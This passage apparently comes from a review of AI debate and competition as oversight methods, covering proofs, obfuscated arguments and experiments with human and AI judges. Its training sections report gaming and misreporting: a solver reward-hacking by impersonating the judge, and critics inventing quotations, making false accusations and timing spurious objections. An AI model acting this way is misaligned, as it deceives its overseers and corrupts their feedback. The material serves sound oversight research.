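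Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) studied this kind of arrangement, which they call *refereed delegation*, for people who hand a computation to several servers they don't trust. Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a computation with 2^30 steps, about a billion. Checking every step at one per second would take a judge 34 years. Instead, the judge asks both systems for the state of the computation at the halfway point. If their answers differ, the judge repeats the process on the first half, and if they match, on the second. Each question halves the number of steps left to search, so after 30 questions the judge is left with a single step. The systems agree on its input but disagree on its output, and the judge can carry it out to see who is right.

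Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers in an enormous range. Alice gives a total for each half of the range, and Bob says which total is wrong. They repeat this with the disputed half until a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

The method has several requirements.

- At least one side has to be honest and know the correct state wherever the judge asks about it. If both sides are wrong, the judge can find out who is right about one step, but that side may have made a mistake somewhere else.
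- The judge has to be able to check a single step. Anyone can read a receipt, but one step in a medical argument may already take a doctor.
- The two sides must really disagree. If both report the same wrong total, the judge has nothing to investigate. Two copies of one AI model may well share a mistake.
- Each step must have a single correct outcome. Irving and colleagues note that this way of checking a simulation fails if chance plays a part in it.

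### A flaw that neither side can find

The honest bookkeeper can say where the other went wrong because she has done the whole sum herself. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

One example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X either. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, she would need to know roughly where the factors are. Narrowing that down completely would amount to factoring the number, which may be beyond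 both systems. If she guesses, the dishonest debater can split the range again.

The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about her proof, saying that it must contain an error somewhere, though he can't tell where. The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater says the other's has a hidden flaw. Checking steps at random hardly helps. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, the judge has to check 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

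Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool anyone, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They worry more about ordinary arguments. A dishonest debater can pick a claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues for that claim, then picks another like it. If his answer is wrong, about five of his first ten claims will be false, and a judge who accepts all ten can be persuaded of almost any conclusion. The debater won't know which five are false, so his opponent can't learn it from him.

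In debates between people, Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct such arguments for every physics question they studied. Honest arguments didn't look very different. Two that they laid out had around 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument written down, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

They conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if it is short enough for somebody to find a flaw by looking at random, or sturdy enough to survive a few flaws. This excludes a lot of expert knowledge. A doctor may be right to feel 90% sure of a diagnosis because she has seen hundreds of similar patients. If she has to justify it in steps that a layperson can check, the argument may be very long and have little to do with how she reached it. She may then be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in a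 rival's version.

### Writing out the whole argument

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step of her argument in a form that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A dishonest Alice can no longer just claim that a number has no factors below X, because she would have to go through the candidates one by one, and there are far too many to write down.

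This is called *doubly-efficient debate* because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself takes, and can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

The paper also covers judgements on which people disagree. Suppose a researcher asks Alice to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and to leave out studies with clear flaws. For each study she leaves out, Alice states how likely a person is to find a clear flaw in it. If she says 75% and Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people whether they see a clear flaw, and Alice wins if about 75% of them do.

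Small errors in many such percentages could add up to a wrong conclusion. The proof therefore uses a number K, chosen so that if no percentage is off by more than one point, the probability of the final answer is off by less than K points. The number of human judgements required grows with the square of K. An argument with thousands of steps that all matter may have a K in the thousands, in which case debate saves the judge very little work. Even when K is 1, the published procedure collects about 20 million judgements on the disputed step, though that number comes from constants in the proof and a practical version could presumably manage with far fewer.

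The method also assumes that the debaters can predict very accurately what people would say about any step. It applies only to arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time. If an AI system reaches a correct answer but can't lay out such an argument for it, doubly-efficient debate doesn't help the judge.

### Putting odds on each claim

Writing everything out can be a great burden. A programmer would have to explain how and why every line of a large program works before anyone had questioned any of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) go back to breaking claims into parts in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, but no longer ask Bob to find the flaw.

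Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into a few smaller ones. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. When Alice correctly says that a figure is too high or too low, she earns points and Bob loses the same number, with more points at stake the further off the figure is.

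Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Under the older rules, Bob had to name the false part, and he would have guessed wrong three times out of four. Now he gives each part a 25% chance of being false. The part Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is usually only 25 percentage points off. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, he is at most about 6 points off, and after five rounds about 0.1, so she gains little by hiding a flaw she can't find herself.

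Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can on average at least match any dishonest Alice without using vastly more computing than she does. But to win, an honest Alice must know the answer to every smaller claim that comes up, and her argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole.

If 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works, the argument that it works is stable, because critics would have to discredit 50 of the 200 before the majority disappeared. A proof with 100 steps that must all hold is less stable, because a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to defeat it. Bob can therefore defeat some correct arguments by slightly underestimating the probability of many of their steps. Alice may be able to find a more stable way to split up her claim, but if none exists, the judge will reject a true answer.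 Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake, since the judge can't tell a fragile argument that is true from one that is false.

The guarantee may also be hard to use in training. Bob's computing needs include a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. That comes to 4,096 for four parts and about a billion for ten. The honest prover's guaranteed average score shrinks as well. If ρ measures how fragile the argument is and d is the number of times the debaters split a claim, the guarantee is only

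1 / ρ^(d + 1)

In the drug example, ρ is 4. With four splits, Alice can count on about 0.001 points on average, although the last round can be worth up to a whole point. It could take a great many debates to tell such a small advantage from luck. An earlier version of the theorem also defined stability incorrectly, an error that three of the co-authors found and fixed.

### How much does the judge have to read?

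If debaters were perfect, the judge would have to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no symbols, that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly.

Take a computation made up of 2^30 simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every one. Bob then names an operation that he says she got wrong, which takes 30 bits, because 30 yes-or-no choices pick out one item from 2^30. The judge reads those 30 bits and three of Alice's entries, namely the disputed result and the two values that went into it. That makes 33 bits. In general, if the computation has s operations, the judge needs to read at most

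log₂(s) + 3

bits, so doubling the size of the computation adds only one bit. They also prove a lower limit. If the answer depends on every bit of a question a million bits long, the judge has to read about 20 bits however clever the debate is. For any problem in PSPACE, the judge's reading grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

These figures are for debaters with unlimited computing power, who would never be stuck on an obfuscated argument, so they may understate how much a shortage of human time matters. The judge reads 33 bits of a record about a billion bits long and trusts Bob to have gone through the rest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether real debaters can come close to this, and how many questions about human values a debate would need. Checking a single logical operation is also far easier than deciding whether one sentence of a contract is fair.

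### When debaters can predict the judge's mistakes

The less of an argument a judge reads, the more the verdict depends on judging that part correctly. Suppose a judge would be wrong about 1% of the steps in an argument. A check of a random step would be right 99% of the time. But in a debate the debaters choose the step, and a dishonest debater who has learnt where the judge goes wrong can try to steer every debate there. Researchers call this *judge hacking*. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed in 2026 that systematic errors of this kind could let dishonest debaters win, and that the three argued a diverse jury might reduce the danger.

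Diversity among judges matters more than their number. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three have the same blind spot, a debater can exploit it as easily as with one judge.

A debate can also be designed for a judge who has blind spots. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving sketches a protocol for a judge who is wrong about at most a small share of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob, who attacks it, may tamper with some of the judge's answers. Alice then presumably needs an argument that holds up despite the tampering, so she can't rely on a handful of answers that might be wrong. As with stability, there will probably be some true claims that she can't defend.

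Wrong verdicts do further damage because the systems learn from them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that earlier theory mostly studied a single debate before a known judge and ignored training. It shows that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a system learns. It also finds cases where adversarial debate isn't the best way to learn from a judge, and proposes a cooperative version.

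The proofs establish how reliable a verdict is only if the judge's reliability is specified first. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this explicit for a person who questions a single AI system. Its guarantees depend on how often a false claim passes a check and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. Both rates vary with the people and the subject, so researchers have to measure them in experiments.

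## What have judges in AI debate experiments been able to determine?

In the first successful experiments, the debaters had information that the judge couldn't see. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had experts debate questions about a short story before a judge who hadn't read it. Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long and that debaters could support their claims with certified quotations. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which one expert argues for a single answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and they needed less information to reach a verdict. When the debaters were more skilled, debate worked better and consultancy worked worse, presumably because a skilled advocate for a wrong answer is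 more persuasive when nobody replies.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judge but used language models as debaters. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer more accurately, and making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further.

It isn't clear from these results whether the debates made judges better at weighing arguments or only gave them information from a text they couldn't read. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrank in earlier work when judges could read the passage too. In 2024 Kenton, Siegel and co-authors tested debate without a hidden text, on subjects that included mathematics, coding and logic. As Carro and colleagues summarise the results, debate didn't consistently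 beat letting the judge answer alone, and it could make the judge less accurate if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. A stronger AI model, the *proposer*, answered a question and argued for its answer. A second copy of that model, the *critic*, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, the *judge*, then decided whether the answer was right. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only from the proposer. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, so the researchers could check every verdict.

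The critic was free to agree, so the setup was closer to a second opinion than to the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, in which one side can win only if the other loses. Consultancy was also harder to beat than in the earlier experiments, because no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

Plain accuracy would be a poor way to score these judges. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves everything is 70% accurate and has told you nothing. Elasky and colleagues therefore use *macro-F1*. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculate

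F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and take the average of the two. The judge who approves everything scores 0.82 on "correct" and 0 on "incorrect", for an average of 0.41. The table shows how much this score changed when the judge heard from a critic. It also shows how often the judge had worked something out for itself when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score from consultancy to debate | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
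|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (may be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (may be chance) | 67% | 53% |

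The first result depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, which was still too large to attribute to chance.

In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. Approving wrong answers is the more useful error to reduce if the verdicts will be used to train the proposer, since a system that gets credit for a wrong answer learns to give more of them.

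Elasky and colleagues think debate helps under two conditions. First, the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings that showed no gain, the critic was slightly worse at this than the judge or less than one point better. Second, the judge has to check what the critic says. If a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, for example, the judge can trace what the program does with that input instead of merely noting that the critic disagrees. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken.

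When both conditions held, the judge scored within three points of the critic, so the judge had learned about as much as the critic had to offer. Further argument added almost nothing, since judges who heard only the opening positions reached the same verdict as those who heard the rebuttals in 94 to 99% of cases. Replacing the critic with a second consultant, who supplied more advocacy but no independent check, did not help on the coding problems.

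Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always held together or failed together, so the experiment can't show which matters more. In *When does debate help a weak judge* (June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal described the condition differently, as a minimum level of ability in the judge. The coding results fit that, since the judge who benefited could solve 65% of the problems unaided, while the other two could solve 59% and 52%. On the puzzles, though, judges who could solve only 12.5% and 29% benefited a great deal, so the minimum would have to depend on the task. The debaters and judge in each pairing also came from the same family of models. A commenter on the paper pointed out that a critic from the judge's own family may miss the same errors, in which case critics from other families might do better.

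### How well do people judge?

In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested 507 human judges across five versions of an experiment. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technical developments. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. Participants picked the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

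People who read a debate were right 41.3% of the time beforehand and 57.6% afterwards, while those who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate clearly improved on people's first guesses, but this is weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. The debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. The groups finished about nine percentage points apart, but judging by the percentages they contained only roughly 92 and 80 people, so the difference could easily be chance.

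Being right 57.6% of the time is also not very good. By the earlier calculation, it corresponds to a correlation r of about 0.24 between the judge's impressions and the truth. People had some idea of when they were right. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were correct 75% of the time, but that is still less often than such confidence implies, and these were only about a quarter of all judgements.

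Groups did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers by a vote that gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (an r of roughly 0.46). Letting people discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

In another version, participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as on the question they had read about. The sample was too small to rule out guessing, so it is uncertain how much reading a debate helps with related questions.

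### AI judges and AI panels

The accuracy of AI judges also matters because they would decide most debates in training. Carro and colleagues had several AI models judge the same debates. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, rounded to whole numbers, when the researchers gave the models no particular starting beliefs.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Clearly more than chance? |
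|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

The facts were probably in most of these models' training data, so a debate could add little. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks and, more tentatively, when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to benefit, while Gemma, a very small model, went from fairly good to no better than chance. People don't fit easily on this scale, because they differ from AI models in much more than ability.

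The researchers then instructed the AI judges to start from a true or a false general belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 judges moved further towards their starting belief. Those with the true belief went from 91% to 93% correct, and those with the false belief went from 13% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with the false belief instead improved from 4% to 20%. The instructions also told the models to argue from an assigned point of view, so some of the resistance to correction may have come from following instructions.

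Adding judges with the same blind spots didn't improve accuracy. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than panels of three. Discussion made the judges conform. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. When three judges had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

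Discussion did help mixed panels, whose members were different models with different assigned backgrounds. With seven members, accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. Because the members differed in both model and background, it isn't clear which difference helped.

### Training debaters to win

The AI debaters in the experiments described so far had not been trained to win, although Khan and colleagues, and Kenton, Siegel and co-authors, sometimes generated several arguments and used the most persuasive one. Thousands of rounds of training to persuade a particular judge may make a system much better at arguing, or at misleading the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters this way in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* and found that judges became more accurate, though again the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't.

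Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested training without hidden information. In RLAIF, or *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, one AI model grades another's answers, and training reinforces whatever gets good grades. The model being trained can then learn to exploit the grader's mistakes instead of improving its answers, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

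Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. In the ordinary version, a solver called Alice wrote a solution and received a higher reward when the judge accepted her answer. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic called Bob, who attacked the solution and received whatever reward Alice didn't. The judge never saw the correct answers. The researchers used them only to monitor the experiment and to train a third version directly on them.

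Without Bob, Alice learned to cheat by including remarks in her solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These remarks appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's rewards continued to rise while her accuracy fell.

With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as correlated with the truth as they had been at the start, and Alice's accuracy held up after it peaked. Her peak was also a little higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without him. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues regard the steadiness as the more important result, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Some of the steadiness may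 come from slower learning, since the debate version made smaller adjustments at each step and spent only half its training on Alice's solutions.

The researchers then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Alice alone fooled this judge very quickly. Adding Bob helped, and allowing Alice to answer him helped more. With that extra round, Alice became almost as accurate under the weakened judge as she had under the normal judge when only Bob was added. The extra round had made no difference with the normal judge.

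The debaters' conduct was less encouraging than their scores. In front of the weakened judge, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and the judge frequently believed him. Alice replied with accusations in capital letters. Her solutions still improved, perhaps because a correct solution remained her best defence.

When Bob's critiques had no length limit, he won almost every time by writing very long ones, because the judge favoured longer arguments. A cap of up to 150 words prevented this but left him little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

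Their paper compares these results with a similar experiment by Wells and co-authors, in which critics did learn to exploit the judge. The solver's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and a weak judge rejected correct solutions more and more often. When the critic had two turns, it would first call a solution correct, then condemn it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A judge can therefore help train a good solver even as its verdicts on individual solutions become less reliable.

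This may happen because some of the judge's mistakes are easier to exploit than to correct, as Bob's training suggests. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for saying correctly whether a solution was right, and he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. He could often tell when the solution was wrong but had trouble getting a weaker judge to see it.

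It is less certain that the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated the effect of training by generating many answers to each question and choosing the ones that a weak judge rated highest. On a set of coding problems, choosing from more answers made the judge more confident but less accurate. This is the danger in the earlier calculation, where a larger menu leads to worse choices when impressions and quality are negatively correlated. On the grid puzzles, by contrast, choosing from more answers raised accuracy by about 20 points.

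Adding a critic stopped the decline on the coding problems. But choosing the most effective of many critiques worked no better, within the margin of error, than using an ordinary one. On a set of formal mathematical proofs, letting the solver reply to the critic lowered accuracy. The experiment used only 28 questions and no actual training. Kenton and colleagues report that their preliminary attempts with an untrained critic did no better than using no critic. The two results may differ because actual training gives the solver more chances to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses.

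### What a verdict leaves undetermined

The researchers in these experiments knew the right answers, so they could score the judges. Outside the laboratory, a judge has only the arguments to go on, with no known answer to check its verdict against.

If a judge can follow the arguments and both sides argue competently, the verdict is some evidence that the winning answer has better support. Suppose two AI systems disagree about whether a tenant can move out early. One quotes a clause that allows it after six months, and the other can't find anything in the contract that overrides the clause. A judge who can read the contract can see which side has the better case without knowing housing law.

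The better-supported answer may still be wrong, because the judge may not have been offered the right one. Suppose a cellar floods, and one system's answer is a burst pipe while the other's is a blocked gutter. The judge finds the pipe dry and the gutter full of leaves, so she favours the gutter, but the water is coming up through the floor. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every judge one true statement and one false one. In the experiments with a proposer and a critic, the judge could reject a bad answer, but rejecting it didn't supply a better one.

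Winning a debate is also weak evidence that a system deserves trust on other subjects. A system that correctly explains the tenant's contract may be bad at telling whether a mole is cancerous. In most of these experiments, both debaters were copies of the same model with different roles, so the verdict couldn't have shown that one system was more trustworthy than the other. A judge would learn more from a long series of wins, but mainly about how well the system persuades judges on questions of that kind. She would also need to see outcomes to learn how often the system had been right.

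A correct answer is also poor evidence about an agent's aims. In one of Kenton and colleagues' tests, the instructions told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and sometimes gave herself away by writing that she was supposed to be wrong. As training continued, she ignored the instruction, because correct answers won more often. Eventually nobody could distinguish her behaviour from that of an Alice with ordinary instructions, so a judge who read only the later solutions couldn't have told which Alice had been told to give wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues call this a fairly mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is easier to override than an aim acquired in training. A purchasing adviser that secretly favours one supplier can likewise win an honest debate whenever that supplier is the best.

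Finally, a verdict can't show that a step is sound if neither the judge nor the opponent can check it. Suppose a system recommends a new sealant for a bridge and says it will last fifty years, based on a pattern in thousands of laboratory tests that it can't put into a short argument. Its opponent can't find a flaw, but the obfuscated arguments problem shows that there may still be one. If the judge accepts the recommendation, she is relying on the opponent's failure to refute a claim that nobody has confirmed. The mathematics experiment has a similar gap because Kenton and colleagues scored only the final answers. Alice could reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and both the judge and the researchers would count her as correct.

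## Can choosing among misaligned AIs replace having an aligned one?

A user learns little about an AI system's aims from seeing it win a debate. That would matter less if rival systems were biased in different directions, because she could play them off against each other. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who can choose among several AI systems, none of which shares her aims. It proves that under certain conditions she does almost as well as she would with a system that shared them.

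Their example is a doctor who gets help with diagnosis and treatment from AI systems made by drug companies. Each company wants patients to be treated well but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. Suppose there are three companies with one drug each, and each company values a prescription at the benefit to the patient, plus 30 if the drug is its own. For one patient, the values might look like this.

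| Prescription | Value to the patient | Value to company A | Value to company B | Value to company C | Average of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 60 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Drug B | 50 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| Drug C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 70 | 50 |

Companies B and C each rank their own drug first, although drug A would help this patient most. But averaging the values that the three companies place on each drug ranks the drugs correctly, and each drug's average is exactly 10 above its value to the patient. Each drug has one maker, so every average gets the same boost and the companies' biases don't change the order.

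Collina and colleagues call the general condition *market alignment*. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the state of the world is y, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the corresponding values for the k candidates. The market is aligned with her, up to an error of ε, if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every action and every state

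|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

In the example, each weight is 1/3, c is −10 and ε is 0. The user doesn't have to know the weights or work out the average, as long as suitable weights exist.

### Why some company would offer what the doctor wants

In the main theorem, each company commits to a *policy*, a fixed rule for how its system will talk to the doctor. She compares all the policies and uses only the system that gives her the best results on average. Each company cares about what she prescribes, even when she uses another company's system. In an *equilibrium*, no company could gain by changing its own policy while the others kept theirs.

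Let V* be what the doctor would get from a perfectly aligned system with the same information. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium she gets at least

V* − 2ε

Suppose the system she uses now brings her patients an average benefit of 60, and an aligned one would bring 75. Any company could offer the aligned policy, and she would switch to it. When ε is 0, the companies' average result changes by exactly as much as the doctor's, so if she gains 15, they gain 15 on average, and at least one of them must gain. This might be a company whose drug she rarely prescribes now because her current system favours a rival's. The company that gains would offer the aligned policy, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

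The general proof allows for an ε above 0. Let V be what the user gets in equilibrium. If V is at least V*, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, any company that offered the aligned policy would win her over, and in equilibrium no company gains by doing so. The weighted average of the companies' values is therefore no higher under the aligned policy than it is now. That average always lies within ε of u − c, which gives

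V* − c − ε ≤ average under the aligned policy ≤ average now ≤ V − c + ε

The constants cancel, leaving V ≥ V* − 2ε. The result would also hold if companies earned a fee whenever the doctor chose their system, since the fee would give the companies she hadn't chosen another reason to make the better offer.

This is a stronger result than a customer could expect from the markets described earlier, where competition lowered prices but often did not reduce cheating. It assumes that every company is able to offer the aligned policy, even though none wants to for its own sake. The theorem deals with companies that have the wrong incentives, but if nobody knows how to make a system behave as an aligned one would, no company can make the winning offer.

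Collina and colleagues also suggest a reading in which the competitors are AI systems whose training went wrong. The assumption then becomes that a misaligned system knows what the user wants and could provide it if doing so served its own aims. That is quite plausible for a very capable system, but the same knowledge and ability would also make it good at deceiving the user.

### Do real models' aims surround a user's?

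Geometrically, market alignment means that the user's aims lie inside or close to the shape whose corners are the candidates' aims. This might happen because commercial interests conflict, as with the drug companies. It might also happen because developers all try to build what the user wants but miss in different directions, so their mistakes average out.

Collina and colleagues calculate how many systems the second route needs. If there are A possible actions and Y possible states, and each system's aims equal the user's plus an independent random error that averages zero, a plain average comes within ε of her aims with probability at least 1 − δ as long as the number of systems exceeds

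(ln(2AY) − ln δ) / (2ε²)

With ten actions, ten states, a 95% chance of success and an ε of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives 415 systems. Even then, the user might fall short of the aligned result by 0.2, a fifth of the scale. The paper names six companies as examples of AI providers. Fewer than 415 systems might well be enough in practice, since the formula gives a number that always works rather than the smallest that could. But the errors have to be independent, because if every developer makes the same mistake, the average contains it however many systems there are.

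To test whether the condition is realistic, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person with common sense would, and treated these ratings as the user's aims. They had a model reword the instructions in 100 ways, to imitate 100 imperfect attempts to capture the same aims. The best weighted combination of the 100 versions had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single version's. When they used people's average ratings of films as the user's aims, the reduction was about 71%.

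A plain average of the versions did much worse, and for films it was further from people's ratings than the best single version was. Independent errors would largely have cancelled in an average of 100, so these versions probably shared a bias, which isn't surprising because the same underlying model produced them all. Developers of competing products might differ more.

Collina and colleagues compared the opinions of nine separate language models with individual Americans' answers to survey questions on subjects such as gender, race and climate. The best combination of the models' opinions, using non-negative weights, came closer to people's answers than any single model did, and adding models generally improved the match.

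These results show that a mixture can fit better than its parts, but they don't show that ε is small, because the definition limits the largest error over all actions and states, while the experiments measured average errors. The proof needs a somewhat weaker condition, which only has to hold on average over the outcomes that occur in equilibrium or under the aligned policy. Nobody has measured the error for those outcomes in a real market.

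Collina and colleagues also simulated the selection game, using small tables of values and up to six candidates. Each candidate began with the policy that suited it best. The candidates then took turns making counter-offers that were better for both the user and themselves, until no such offers remained. The user always got at least what the theorem guarantees. In some cases the worst equilibrium gave her exactly that, so the guarantee can't be strengthened without further assumptions. Going from one candidate to two usually helped her a lot. A program computed the best replies from the tables, so the simulation checks the theorem but provides little evidence about how companies would behave.

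### One policy for everyone, or one for each user

Companies serve many users with different aims. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition can still protect each user. The answer depends on whether a company can offer each user a different policy, as with a chatbot that has user accounts, or must offer everyone the same one, as with a model that anybody can download.

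With personalised policies, the original argument works for each user separately. It requires a company's aims to split into separate parts, one for each user, and each user's aims to be close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. Every user then does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with an aligned system. A new limitation is that the companies may know different things, and the comparison is with an aligned system that has only the information they share. If only one company knows about a side effect, the theorem doesn't guarantee that competition will reveal it.

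Competition can fail completely under the same condition when everyone gets the same policy. Collina and colleagues prove this with an example that works roughly like this. Ana and Ben each run a shop, and one of 100 new products will sell well next month. Two AI companies know which one. Stocking the right product is worth 90 to a shopkeeper, keeping the usual stock is worth 10, and a blind guess is worth 0.9 on average. Company 1 gains 25 if Ana stocks the right product and 75 if Ben keeps his usual stock. Company 2 has the same interests with Ana and Ben swapped.

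If company 1 has to tell everyone the same thing, it can't help Ana without also helping Ben, which would mean giving up 75 to gain 25. Company 2 faces the same tradeoff, so neither company reveals anything useful, and each shopkeeper earns 10 instead of 90. If the companies can talk to the two shopkeepers separately, company 1 gains by telling Ana and company 2 gains by telling Ben, whatever the other company does. Both shopkeepers then earn 90.

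A stricter condition can protect users even when they all get the same policy. Each company's aims must be close to a weighted sum of its users' aims, and the companies must be able to reveal everything they know, or meet a similar requirement. But one new user can undo this protection, because a company that badly wants the newcomer to stay uninformed may stop informing everybody. Existing users with personalised policies don't face this risk.

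Collina and colleagues also tested these conditions on the survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. Adding models improved the fit for the weaker condition, but some groups were persistently harder to match. Among political groups, this was always the very conservative group. The error for the stricter condition was about 30 to 40% larger than for the weaker one.

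Personalisation seems to help users in this theory partly because the theory treats their aims as fixed. A company that knows each user well may also be able to change what that user wants.

### What if the user misjudges the candidates?

In the theorem, the user knows exactly how well each system would serve her. The paper doesn't cover a weak judge, who doesn't know this exactly, but a short additional step extends its proof to that case.

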